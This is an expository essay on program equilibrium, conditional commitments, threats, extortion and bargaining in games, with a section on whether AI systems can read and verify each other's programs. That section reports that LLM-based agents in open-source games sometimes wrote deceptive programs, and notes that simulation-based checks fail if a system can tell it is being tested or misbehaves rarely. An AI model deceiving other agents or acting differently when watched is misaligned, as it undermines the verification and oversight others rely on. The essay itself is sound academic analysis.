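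PrudentBot's second condition tests how the other program would behave in a counterfactual match. Barasz and colleagues prove that some test of this kind is necessary. If a program relies on proofs alone, looks only at how its opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with an unconditional cooperator.

No program does best against every opponent, since somebody could always write one that cooperates with all programs except that one.

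### Running the other program

Perhaps the most natural approach is to run the other program and see what it does. But if both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program with itself as the opponent and copies the result.

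When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a chance ε of stopping the chain, so the chain eventually stops. The last program cooperates, the one before copies it, and so on back to the start, so both players cooperate. If ε is 5 per cent, each program sets off 19 nested simulations on average. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with the earlier rounds taking place inside the simulations.

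In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a program that always defects against the simulating program gets 4 with probability ε and 2 otherwise, or 2 + 2ε on average. This is less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation if ε is below one half. The simulating program loses a little in such a match, because it gets 1 instead of 2 with probability ε. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chain of simulations longer.

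Simulation also works with willing partners whose code is different, even FairBot, because it depends only on what they do. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program cooperates too, either outright or by copying. So if there is a proof that the simulating program always cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and therefore the simulating program does. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, and a FairBot with a high enough search limit finds it. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) covers such mixed pairs.

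| | Exact copy | Rewritten copy | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text comparison** | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| **FairBot** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| **PrudentBot** | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |
| **Simulation** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects, except with probability ε |

### The two folk theorems

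Programs like these can support many outcomes besides cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Folk theorems describe which outcomes they can support. The name comes from a similar result about repeated games that circulated among game theorists before anyone published it.

According to Tennenholtz's theorem, a combination of payoffs can result from a program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and individually rational. It is feasible if the players can produce it by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random. It is individually rational if each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to. In a two-player game where both can randomise, this lowest payoff equals the player's security level.

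To support a given joint policy, all players submit the same program text. It specifies each player's part in the policy and the punishment that would hold that player to the lowest payoff. If all the texts match, each program plays its part. If one player's text differs, the other programs carry out that player's punishment, so the player cannot gain by deviating.

The theorem assumes that the players use an agreed programming language and that every program can read every other in full. All programs must finish, which Tennenholtz ensures by not allowing loops. A program can output a probability for each action, but each player must submit one program rather than choosing among several at random. The theorem also considers only one deviating player at a time, so it doesn't protect against groups that deviate together.

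Kalai and colleagues' commitment folk theorem covers more payoffs because players can coordinate their random choices. In one of their games, two players each choose to fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, neither gets anything. If the players fight independently with the same probability, each can average at most 3⅛. If they could draw lots to decide who fights, each would average 5.

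The players can randomize over joint actions without an outside lottery. Each player chooses a commitment device with three parts: a proposed lottery over joint actions, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the proposals match, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum for the draw. For example, the players might agree that Row fights alone if the result is below one half and Column fights alone otherwise. If Row chose 0.7 and Column 0.6, the result is 0.3, so Row fights. As long as one player picks a number uniformly at random, the other cannot influence the odds. If the proposals differ, both devices play their fallback actions. In this example both fallbacks are to fight, which gives each player 2.

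The theorem is that every two-player game with finitely many actions has a single collection of devices that can support every individually rational payoff, including those that need a joint lottery. The collection is voluntary, meaning that a player can always play the original game without committing. It generally has to be infinite, though a finite one can approximate it as closely as desired. Each device contains a number, so the players also have to choose their devices at random. The drivers in Chicken can therefore get 2.5 each without a shared coin.

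Both constructions avoid circularity by making each commitment depend on the identity of the other. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, point out that this rules out cooperation with other devices that would act in the same way. They use simulation to avoid this problem and extend the method to players with private information. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, that players who don't talk beforehand are unlikely to choose matching devices because so many outcomes are possible.

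### Folk theorems and the bomb

In the destruction game, each player can hold the other to 0 by destroying, so a program equilibrium can produce any feasible pair of payoffs above (0, 0). For example, Row gets 4 and Column gets 1 if both submit the same program, which has Row defect and Column cooperate if the two program texts match, and destroys if they don't. Column gets 1 by submitting this program and 0 by submitting any other. The same threat earlier required Column to move first, but here it works even though both players act at the same time.

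The same method supports the reverse outcome, in which Column gets 4 and Row gets 1, as well as mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Mutual destruction is an equilibrium, as it was in the original game. Making commitments conditional doesn't exclude any of the original bad outcomes, and it adds some new ones.

If both players have given up Destroy, their security levels return to 2, so only outcomes that give each player at least 2 remain possible. The most Row can get is 3.5, if Column always cooperates and Row defects half the time, which leaves Column with exactly 2. Mutual cooperation is still possible, but so is mutual defection.

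A player who gives up Destroy alone is exposed to the other's threat, so the commitment to give it up has to be conditional. Each player could commit to a clause such as "I give up Destroy if you have made this same commitment, and otherwise I keep it." If both do so, they have made a joint commitment, which restricts them to a subset of the joint policy space but leaves them free to choose within it.

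The players should complete this stage before they submit programs for the game itself. If they decide everything at once, mutual renunciation is only one of the program equilibria, and the one based on Row's threat is still available. Kalai and colleagues suggest studying commitments that only narrow the players' options and commitments that build up gradually, but they leave the theory to later work.

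Whether the players would agree to renounce Destroy depends on what they expect to happen if they don't. If talks would otherwise end in mutual defection or destruction, neither would lose anything by renouncing it. But if Row expects to get 4 by threatening Column, Row would lose at least 0.5 by renouncing it.

### What simulation can and cannot enforce

Tennenholtz's theorem relies on comparing the programs' texts, which fails when two programs that would both cooperate are written differently. Proofs about how the other program will behave may be impossible to find if it is a large neural network. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, therefore ask how much programs can achieve through simulation alone.

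The first obstacle is having more than two players. With three, each program would have to simulate two others, each of which would simulate two more. If ε is 5 per cent, the chance that this process ever stops is no more than about 5.3 per cent. In Cooper and colleagues' solution, each program first draws a random number that determines how many levels of simulation it will run. It then controls the random numbers that the simulated programs receive so that each of them runs fewer levels, which ensures that the process stops. The programs also have to store and reuse results, because otherwise their average running time can be infinite.

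If all programs have access to the same random numbers, Cooper and colleagues recover a full folk theorem. The programs can then support any feasible payoffs, including those that need a joint lottery, as long as each player gets strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could hold it to.

Without shared random numbers, simulation is not always enough. One example is a game in which three pirates have 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. Any pirate can also hire a lawyer. If any two do, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but a single pirate who hires a lawyer cannot stop a defector.

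Programs that compare each other's text can support a payoff of 10 each. If one pirate submits a different program, both of the others notice and hire lawyers, so the deviator gets 9. But if the pirates rely on simulations, the first can submit a program that defects with probability three quarters. Each of the others independently has a three-quarters chance of seeing it defect, so they both hire lawyers only nine times in sixteen, and sometimes do so when the first pirate has cooperated. The deviator gets 10.75 on average, or about 10.66 if the others respond to a defection by defecting themselves. Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based programs can support 10 each without shared random numbers, given mild conditions on when programs must halt.

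Simulating the other agent's program more than once can remove its incentive to be greedy some of the time. In another of their games, an investor has $3 and can keep it or send it to a trustee. If the investor sends it, the money doubles to $6, and the trustee can keep all of it or return $4. Suppose the investor's program simulates the trustee's program once and sends the money only if the simulated trustee returns $4. A trustee that always returns $4 gets $2. If its program instead keeps everything a quarter of the time, the investor sends the money three times in four, and the trustee gets $2.25 on average. But if the investor sends the money only when the trustee returns $4 in two independent simulations, the same program earns about $1.69 on average. No other probability of keeping everything earns the trustee more than $2, so its best policy is to always return $4.

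### The logical handshake

In a logical handshake, each agent does its part of a joint policy only if it has checked that the others will do theirs. The simplest example is two FairBots cooperating with each other.

Each agent's code must be legible, meaning that the others can work out what it will do. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* sketches a module for working this out. It takes a program, the input that program will receive and a list of acceptable outputs in order of preference. It returns a proof that the program will produce one of these outputs, or an error message if it finds no proof. In that case, the agent can take a safe default action, such as defecting.

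The agents must also aim at the same joint policy. Suppose both players in the fight-or-relinquish game want to maximise their total payoff. Two joint policies give a total of 10, one in which Row fights alone and one in which Column does. If each player's program picks the one that favours its own side, both fight and get 2, and if each picks the other one, both relinquish and get nothing. They need a shared rule for breaking ties, such as the joint lottery. Barasz and colleagues note that their results don't show how to settle such conflicts. Agents who want different joint policies have a harder problem. Timing also matters, because in Chicken an agent can benefit from being the one whose decision the other predicts, as *Logical Time* observes.

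Finally, the agents have to verify behaviour in branches that they will never reach. If Row's program cooperates with Column's, Column still needs to know what Row's program would have done if Column had submitted a program that defects. Watching the two programs cooperate doesn't reveal this, because an unconditional cooperator would cooperate too. If the two programs have the same text, Column can find the answer by reading its own. A proof can cover a specific alternative, as in PrudentBot's second condition, and a simulation can run Row's program against a stand-in for the alternative.

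Renouncing Destroy requires still more, because Column must know that Row's program won't destroy in response to anything. No method can decide this for every program. But Row can make the check easy by submitting a program that contains no command to destroy and runs on a machine that accepts no other instructions. The agent that wants others to believe its commitment then has to prove it.

### How far present AI systems meet these requirements

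Software that analyses other software already exists. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* cites Mayhem, which won a 2016 contest run by the US military research agency DARPA. Mayhem traces the possible paths through a compiled program without its source code, and organisations have used it to find thousands of bugs. Such tools suit ordinary programs, whose instructions people wrote to perform definite steps. Parties can also read the code of smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreements automatically.

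Large neural networks are a much harder case. Their behaviour depends on many numerical parameters that don't correspond to readable instructions, so Cooper and colleagues favour simulation. Simulation requires access to the same system that will later act, and the simulated copy must not be able to tell that it is in a test. Simulation also provides only samples of the system's behaviour. If a system destroys in one case in a thousand, a hundred independent test runs have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

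Barasz and colleagues are cautious about the practical value of their theorems. On whether intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, they write, "In a word, no, not yet." They consider the perfectly reliable exchange of source code especially artificial, and they warn that even the bounded programs might take impractically long to run.

An AI system could avoid some of these problems by writing a short program to act in its place. Other agents would then only have to understand the program, even if the system that wrote it is opaque. They would still need to be sure that the program will make the decision and that the system cannot override it.

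Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied whether large language models can write and read such programs. They tested leading models on predicting what programs would do and on classifying their strategies. They also had model-based agents submit programs in two-player games and in evolutionary settings, which allowed them to compare the success of different strategies. The agents adapted their programs over repeated games. Some programs were payoff-maximising, some cooperative and some deceptive.

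The cooperative programs are evidence that language models can find conditional strategies without a researcher supplying the code. The deceptive programs suggest that it is risky to rely on a language model to read another agent's program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe approximate program equilibria, so their results don't establish that the agents reached the exact equilibria of the folk theorems.

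*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code, and gives the FairBot argument as an example of what conditioning on that code makes possible. But FairBot cooperates only once it has a proof, and a language model may misread the code.

The harm from a wrong reading depends on the game and on what a program does when it judges the other unwilling. Suppose two willing programs each have a 5 per cent chance of misjudging the other. If a program defects when it judges its partner unwilling, each player in the prisoner's dilemma gets 2.95 on average instead of 3. A disguised defector that fools its reader with probability f gets 2 + 2f, so it does better than an honest player only if f is above 47.5 per cent. If the programs destroy instead of defecting, f must be above about 68 per cent, but two honest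 players average only 2.71. The harsher response deters disguise even when it succeeds more often, but makes honest mistakes more harmful.

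## Threats that prevent the outcome they threaten

A program that destroys whenever it judges its partner unwilling is making a threat with the aim of never having to carry it out.

1. Row is ready to harm Column if Column takes a certain action.
2. Column can verify this.
3. Column would rather avoid the action than suffer the harm, and it chooses accordingly.
4. Column therefore avoids the action, and Row never does the harm.
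5. Row prefers this result to what it would get if it were not ready to do the harm.

Row can therefore benefit from being ready to carry out a threat even if carrying it out never benefits Row. In the destruction game, being ready to destroy gives Row a payoff of 4, although destroying would leave it with 0.

None of these premises concerns whether Row's demand is fair, so the argument applies to a robber as well as to a state that deters an invasion. The first and third premises are also hard to reconcile. Zagare (2023) objects in *Double Deterrence* that deterrence theory assumes the players are rational when they are being deterred and irrational when they are deterring others. He quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1959 that the enemy must expect "us to be vindictive and irrational if he attacks us."

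A binding commitment removes this difficulty, because a player who has no choice left does not need to be irrational to carry out the threat. But people and governments often have only their intentions, and philosophers disagree about whether an intention can also remove the difficulty.

### Kavka's paradoxes

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nuclear power that can prevent an attack only by threatening to retaliate. It has to mean the threat, because its rival would probably learn of a bluff through leaks or spies. Yet if the attack came, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race.

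Kavka defines a special deterrent situation by four conditions. First, the defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people to prevent a terrible injustice. Second, forming that intention would very likely prevent the injustice. Third, the threatened harm is about as great as the harm it would prevent, or smaller. Fourth, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to inflict the threatened harm if deterrence failed.

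Kavka argues that in such a situation it is right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This contradicts the principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. The principle seems to cover conditional intentions too. For example, a man who intends to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again is not a better person just because the neighbour never does.

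Kavka replies that a deterrent intention is unusual because its purpose is to prevent the situation in which the agent would act on it. The defender may have no desire to retaliate. The intention also affects other people's behaviour whether or not the defender acts on it, and a moral assessment has to include those effects. Finkelstein likewise says in *Threats and Preemptive Practices* that a commander may threaten disproportionate retaliation that would ordinarily be wrong to carry out.

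Kavka's conclusion depends on the assumption that, when a catastrophe threatens, one should do whatever has the best expected consequences, provided that this involves at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. The argument therefore doesn't justify threats that are fairly likely to fail. It also won't persuade someone who thinks that intending to kill innocent people is always wrong.

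Two further paradoxes follow. A rational and morally good agent cannot form the intention to carry out the threat, because it knows it would have conclusive reasons not to do so. It might therefore be right for such an agent to corrupt itself, for example by undergoing re-education that makes it vengeful. An agent that is already vengeful might even do wrong by reforming.

Kavka mentions two alternatives: handing the decision to somebody known to be vengeful or to a machine that retaliates automatically. A player who submits a program that destroys in response to defection has built such a machine. The player doesn't have to corrupt itself, but it is still responsible for the risk that the machine will retaliate.

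Kavka's paradox may rarely arise in practice. Kavka concedes that bluffing will usually be promising, though he adds that writers on nuclear strategy often say that only a real intention to retaliate will deter. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, notes that a defender might also deter by appearing liable to uncontrolled rage or by leaving the other side unsure what will happen. He accepts the paradox but thinks it has nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence the United States actually practised.

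### Is it rational to carry out a threat that has failed?

In 1984, the philosopher David Gauthier argued that retaliation can be rational even when it does no good. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) reconstructs his reasoning as follows. Intending to retaliate gives the defender the best prospects, so the intention is rational. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational, so retaliating must be rational too.

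It would help the defender if retaliation were rational, but that does not make it rational. Gauthier answered this objection by arguing that a rational agent should choose dispositions instead of judging each action separately. An action is then rational if it comes from a disposition that it was in the agent's interest to adopt.

Lewis rejects this step. Forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are different actions, so one can be right and the other wrong. Lewis calls a person who does both a strange mixture of good and evil, and sees no need for a single verdict.

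In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) describes a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who knows what the drug does, sees that threatening him is pointless. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug is rational and the resulting disposition is useful, but burning the manuscripts is not rational and does nothing to get rid of the robber.

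MacIntosh reports that Mark Vorobej objects to Gauthier's argument on its own terms. A disposition to retaliate is best before an attack, but after one, deterrence has already failed and the best disposition is not to retaliate. An agent who always acts on the best disposition would therefore change it and not retaliate. The enemy can work this out in advance, so the original disposition wouldn't deter anyone. MacIntosh thinks retaliation can be rational, but only because the defender had good reason to change its preferences beforehand.

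Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, withdrew his defence of deterrence. His new test compares carrying out a commitment with never having made it. Suppose a farmer gets help with his harvest by sincerely promising to help his neighbour two weeks later. When the time comes, he would rather not help, because he is about to sell his farm and move to Florida. But he is still better off helping than if he had never promised and had harvested alone, so under this test it is rational for him to keep his word.

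Suppose two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane, and one threatens to stop if the other stops. If the threat fails, carrying it out is irrational because the lane then decays, which is worse for the threatener than having made no threat and maintained the lane alone.

The test gives the same results in the destruction game. If Row promises to cooperate and Column also cooperates, Row gets 3 by keeping its promise, compared with 2 if it had never promised. If Row threatens to destroy and Column defects anyway, Row gets 0 by carrying out the threat, compared with 2 if it had never threatened.

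The test also rules out some useful promises. In another of Gauthier's examples, a farmer gets 5 if he and his neighbour don't help each other. If they do, he gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, an average of 6.4. But if he is unlucky, the test requires him to break his promise, because he would have done better without it. The neighbour gets 10 if the farmer returns the help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 if neither helps. If the promise holds only when the farmer is lucky, the neighbour expects 8 from helping and so refuses.

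Gauthier deals with such cases by applying the test to whole policies. Suppose Row makes ten threats in games like the destruction game, and nine succeed. It gets 4 nine times and 0 once, totaling 36, compared with 20 if it had never threatened anyone. Carrying out the failed threat is then part of a policy that has left Row better off. But if destruction left Row with -100 instead of 0, one failure would outweigh the gains from all nine successes. Gauthier concludes that a rational agent cannot sincerely make such an apocalyptic threat, however unlikely it is to fail.

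All sides of this debate accept that being ready to retaliate can be useful, but they disagree about whether a rational agent who remains free to reconsider can be ready. The disagreement matters less for a program that will carry out the threatened destruction regardless of what its author later prefers, since the author doesn't have to find destruction rational when the time comes.

### Extortion and fair demands

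An agent's commitment can help or hurt the other side, depending on which actions are available. Suppose Column chooses first, and Row commits in advance to how it will reply. Without Destroy, Row has only four policies: always cooperate, always defect, copy Column, or do the opposite. Column does best by cooperating if Row copies and by defecting otherwise. Row therefore commits to copying, and both get 3.

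When Destroy is available, Row does better with its earlier threat, "cooperate while I defect, or I destroy". The threat would work just as well if Row promised to cooperate after Column destroyed, because either player can ruin both by destroying.

The threat also works with more extreme payoffs. Suppose that when one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Mutual defection gives each player 1, and any destruction gives both players an infinite loss. Column still cooperates while Row defects, even though Column then gets 0.

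Column has a bomb too, so the bomb alone does not explain Row's advantage. Row gains because it chooses its policy by predicting Column's response, while Column treats Row's policy as fixed. (If both try to commit like this, their demands may be incompatible.)

Some writers on decision theory distinguish appropriate threats, which hold others to a fair outcome, from extortion, which demands more. In the destruction game, "cooperate, or I defect" is appropriate if mutual cooperation is fair, while "cooperate while I defect, or I destroy" is extortion. A threat can also be objectionable for the harm it risks, even when its demand is fair. For example, "cooperate as I do, or I destroy" demands only mutual cooperation but backs that demand with an unnecessarily harsh penalty.

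Judging whether a demand is fair usually requires a baseline, such as what would happen if talks failed. If that baseline is destruction instead of mutual defection, even Row's extortion leaves Column better off, and Row could describe it as a favour.

Two tests that avoid choosing a baseline fail to separate fair threats from unfair ones. The first asks whether the threatener would do the harm anyway, which is the basis of Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings. A strong state that says it will seize an island unless its neighbour pays may well prefer to seize the island, which makes its demand a warning but no less extortionate. The second asks whether Row would make the threat if it knew that Column would ignore it. This test does not distinguish a robber from a state that threatens to retaliate against an invasion, since neither would make a threat it knew would be ignored.

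Symmetry is a better way to decide what is fair because it requires no assumption about what happens if talks fail. The destruction game is the same for both players, so a rule that treats them alike must give them equal payoffs. The highest equal payoffs are 3 each, so that is the fair outcome.

Most real conflicts are asymmetrical. Suppose Row and Column can share 10 if they reach a deal, and otherwise Row gets 4 and Column gets nothing. Dividing the 10 equally gives each of them 5, while dividing equally the 6 that the deal adds gives Row 7 and Column 3. If Row threatens to walk away unless it gets 7, it is demanding its fair share under the second rule but extorting 2 under the first. The second rule also gives Row a reason to increase its no-deal payoff before the talks begin, perhaps by making another threat.

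Moral philosophers often use rights as the baseline. Farrell, in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, starts from cases in which someone's wrongful conduct forces another person to choose between harming him and being harmed. He argues that the grounds for self-defence here also justify some deterrent violence. This principle separates the defender from the robber only once we know whose conduct is wrongful. Two states that claim the same island can both accept it and each consider the other the aggressor.

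In games without an obvious symmetry, whether a threat is appropriate or extortionate depends on a baseline that the parties have to settle some other way. Two programs designed to resist extortion may fail to cooperate only because their authors chose different baselines.

### Does being ready to fight bring more peace?

Appropriate threats can defend peace. An agent that will fight back may see less violence than one that never fights, because it gives others no reason to attack. We can call this policy conditional nonviolence.

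Suppose two neighbours face the payoffs of Chicken. Peace gives each of them 3. If one attacks and the other doesn't resist, the attacker gets 4 and the victim gets 1. If the victim fights back, both get 0. A self-interested neighbour will therefore attack an unconditional pacifist but not a conditional one, who fights back if attacked. FairBot has a similar advantage over a program that always cooperates, because a partner can't profit by defecting against FairBot.

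The comparison with FairBot has limits, though. FairBot responds to defection by defecting, which is far milder than war. Also, readiness to retaliate deters only attacks that would otherwise benefit the attacker. In the destruction game, being ready to answer a bomb with a bomb adds no deterrence, because a player who destroys gets 0 whatever the other does.

A more serious objection is that a policy can lead to fewer attacks and still be worse. Suppose 30 per cent of neighbours would attack a pacifist, who therefore gets 2.4 on average. Conditional nonviolence deters them all, but war sometimes breaks out through accident or madness. If each side gets 0 from war, conditional nonviolence is better as long as the chance of war is below 20 per cent. If each side gets −100, the chance must be below about 0.6 per cent. At that payoff, a 1 per cent chance of war makes conditional nonviolence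 worse on average than pacifism, even though the pacifist is attacked thirty times as often.

McMahan (1986) makes a comparable argument about nuclear weapons, weighing a lower probability of a very bad outcome against a higher probability of a less bad one. He concludes that the United States would do better to give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally and rely on non-nuclear defence than to continue its policy of deterrence, though he does not claim that this would be the best policy of all. Because he keeps non-nuclear defence, his argument counts against the most destructive threats but is compatible with milder ones.

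Retaliation may also fall on the wrong people. Lewis points out that most of the victims of an American nuclear strike would have been powerless subjects of the Soviet leadership, who themselves lived under its threats. This problem is missing from a two-player game, where each state is modeled as a single person who decides to attack and then suffers the consequences.

An agent that can fight back can often also attack or extort, so conditional nonviolence reassures a neighbour only if the neighbour can also verify the promise not to attack first. Schelling's twenty men faced the same problem with their robber, who would surrender only if he could trust them to spare him.

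### Opponents who ignore incentives

A threat works only if it changes the target's behaviour. If Column will defect no matter what, Row must either carry out its threat to destroy and get 0, or break its word. If Row instead responds to defection by defecting, it gets 2.

Suppose one opponent in ten always defects, and the rest choose whatever gives them the highest payoff. Row commits to cooperating with opponents who cooperate. It gets 2.7 on average if it destroys against those who defect, and 2.9 if it defects against them. Either penalty is enough to make the responsive opponents cooperate, so Row gains nothing from the harsher one.

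The harder case is an extortioner who won't back down. Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One regularly tries to enslave the other by threatening to explode a bomb. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats, and expects the threats to stop. But in a momentary lapse, the first person threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut, and he will carry out the threat.

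Ignoring threats was a sensible disposition to acquire, but if the man acts on it now, he will die to keep a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational for him to refuse to hand it over. He later limited his view to dispositions that the agent still has reason to think have made his life go better. Parfit replies with a case in which the disposition has already saved the man's life once. The revised view implies that he should still refuse, even if a rescue party has just landed and will free him as soon as he hands over the coconut. Parfit thinks this is absurd because past benefits give the man no reason to die now.

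Whether it is better to become a refuser depends on how often such cases arise. Suppose Column faces opponents who can threaten to destroy unless it cooperates while they defect. A fraction u of them have committed to the threat without considering how Column will respond. The others threaten only those who would yield, and otherwise settle for mutual defection. If Column always yields, it gets 1 every time. If it is known to refuse, it gets 0 from the first group and 2 from the second, or 2(1 − u) on average. Refusing is better if u is below one half. If the second group would cooperate with a refuser, refusing is better if u is below two thirds.

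These averages apply before Column knows which kind of opponent it has met. Once it faces an extortioner who will certainly carry out the threat, refusing lowers Column's payoff in that game by 1, and any benefit has to come from other games.

That benefit may go to other people. Suppose someone learns of an extortioner's ruin and decides not to extort a third player, who then gets 2 instead of 1. The third player gains as much as Column lost by refusing. If Column's refusal spares two or more players, potential victims gain overall as a group, though Column doesn't unless it is one of those spared. If the refusal changes nobody's behaviour, Column loses 1, the extortioner loses 4, and nobody gains.

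A program that never yields may have an author who does respond to incentives. Authors who expect other programs to refuse extortion have less reason to write extortionate ones, even if those programs could not change course once they were running. Refusal does nothing to deter an opponent that came about by accident or copied its threats without considering their results. (Column could also refuse only some of the time, which is a standard response to unfair offers.)

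### The cost of punishing by mistake

Even if all players respond to incentives, a threat can be carried out by mistake if somebody misjudges what has happened. Suppose two players agree to cooperate, and a monitor checks their programs just before they act. If the monitor reports a breach, both players carry out an agreed penalty. The monitor catches every real breach but raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time.

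Honest players expect 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 2 = 2.95 each if the penalty is Defect, and 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 if it is Destroy. (The earlier example with the same error rate gave 2.71 because each program could misjudge the other separately.) A player who breaks the agreement gets 2 under Defect and 0 under Destroy, so both penalties deter. Destroy therefore lowers each honest player's expected payoff by 0.1 without preventing anything that Defect would not.

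The risk can be serious even when the average loss is small. Over fourteen rounds with independent false alarms, two honest players are more likely than not to suffer at least one mistaken destruction. If destruction is infinitely bad, any chance of a false alarm outweighs every finite benefit of the agreement.

The milder penalty also avoids the paradoxes about carrying out a pointless threat. After a reported breach, each player expects the other to defect, so its best response is to defect too. Neither has to bind itself to do something it would rather not do.

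But if the monitor misses some real breaches, Defect may not be enough to deter a player from breaking the agreement in the hope of getting 4. With the same rate of false alarms, the monitor must catch at least 52.5 per cent of breaches for Defect to deter cheating, but only about 29 per cent for Destroy to do so. If it catches 40 per cent, a player facing Defect expects 3.2 from cheating and 2.95 from honesty, while a player facing Destroy expects 2.4 from cheating and 2.85 from honesty.

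In that case, the players can still deter cheating without making destruction certain. They can use a shared random draw to destroy after 36 per cent of reported breaches and defect after the rest. This is just enough to make cheating unprofitable, and it gives honest players about 2.91 each. They would do better with a monitor that caught 53 per cent of breaches instead of 40, because they could then leave the bomb out of their agreement and expect 2.95 each.

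## When both sides commit to incompatible demands

Row's threat in the destruction game earned it 4 because Column had made no commitment. If Column had committed to the same threat, each would insist on defecting while the other cooperates, so neither would cooperate and both would destroy.

Researchers more often attribute conflict to a lack of commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists strategic uncertainty and the inability to commit credibly to peaceful agreements as two widely recognised causes of costly conflict. The ability to commit removes the second cause but can worsen the uncertainty, because each side may commit before it knows what the other has done.

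### Bargaining with commitments that may fail

Schelling argued in 1956 that a bargainer can gain by committing to a demand, since the other side must then accept it or go without a deal. Vincent Crawford modeled this idea formally in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). Two bargainers announce demands at the same time. If the demands together exceed what there is to share, each bargainer either sticks to its demand or backs down and takes what the other has left. If both stick, there is no deal. A bargainer that backs down also incurs a loss. Each learns the size of its own loss only after making its demand, and cannot see the other's.

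As Dutta (2011) explains in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Crawford showed that the bargainers may fail to agree, and that every equilibrium carries this risk if high costs of backing down are improbable. Being able to back down easily makes it less risky to try an aggressive demand, even though it might be expected to make agreement easier. A bargainer who turns out to have a high cost will hold to its demand, and its opponent will probably have a low cost and can give in. If both bargainers reason this way, both make aggressive demands, and occasionally both turn out to have high costs and neither backs down.

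The hidden costs matter because, as Chlaß and Miettinen note, bargainers reach an efficient agreement in models where they know each other's costs and chance plays no part. In those models, commitment typically affects only who gets the larger share.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, assume that an attempt to commit has a small cost c and succeeds with probability q. They find that if q is below 1, only one outcome survives iterated strict dominance, which means repeatedly discarding any policy that does worse than some alternative whatever the other side does. In that outcome, conflict occurs with probability q².

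To see why in a simple case, suppose the bargainers have 100 to share and split it equally if neither is committed. If only one is committed, the other accepts whatever is left.

1. Committing to 50 or less is a waste of money. A bargainer who waits gets 50 if the other side is uncommitted, and otherwise takes what the other side has left. This is never worse than having committed to 50 or less, and it saves the cost.
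2. All the remaining demands are above 50, so no two of them are compatible. A demand now pays only if the other side ends up uncommitted, and then the other side accepts anything. The best demand is therefore the whole 100.
3. If the other side waits, attempting to commit to 100 adds 50q to a bargainer's average payoff. If the other side makes the same attempt, it still adds 50q(1 − q). Both bargainers therefore make the attempt, as long as c is smaller than that.

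If q is one half, both attempts succeed a quarter of the time, and the bargainers then reach no deal. Each gets 37.5 on average, before subtracting c, when both could have had 50 if neither had tried to commit. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does.

More reliable commitments do not solve the problem. If attempts to commit never fail, Ellingsen and Miettinen find three outcomes. In two of them one side takes everything, and in the third conflict is very likely. In the simple version with c = 1, each bargainer in the third outcome attempts to commit 98 per cent of the time. An attempt earns an extra 50 only if the other side waits, and at that rate the 2 per cent chance of this just covers the cost. Conflict follows 96 per cent of the time, and each side's expected payoff is 1. An earlier paper, *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and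 Miettinen 2007), concludes that when commitments are irrevocable, the parties cannot reach an efficient compromise even if they can freely pay each other, and the only alternative to costly conflict is for one party to have authority over the other.

These results depend on when the parties can commit. *Disagreement and Authority* and its successor describe a single round of commitment. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* explains that clashes may be unavoidable if the parties can attempt to commit only before negotiations and cannot be sure their attempts will succeed.

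### Demands of 60 or 40

Conflict is less likely if nobody can demand everything. Suppose two agents have 100 to divide, and each must commit to a demand of 60 or 40 before seeing the other's. If both demand 40, they split the 100 evenly, but if both demand 60, they get nothing.

| | Column demands 40 | Column demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row demands 40** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Row demands 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

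This is a version of Chicken. In its symmetric equilibrium, each agent demands 60 with some probability p. An agent will randomise only if both demands have the same average payoff. Demanding 60 earns 60(1 − p), and demanding 40 earns 40p + 50(1 − p), or 50 − 10p. These are equal when p = 0.2. Conflict then occurs 4 per cent of the time, and each agent expects 48, which is 2 less than it would get if both always demanded 40.

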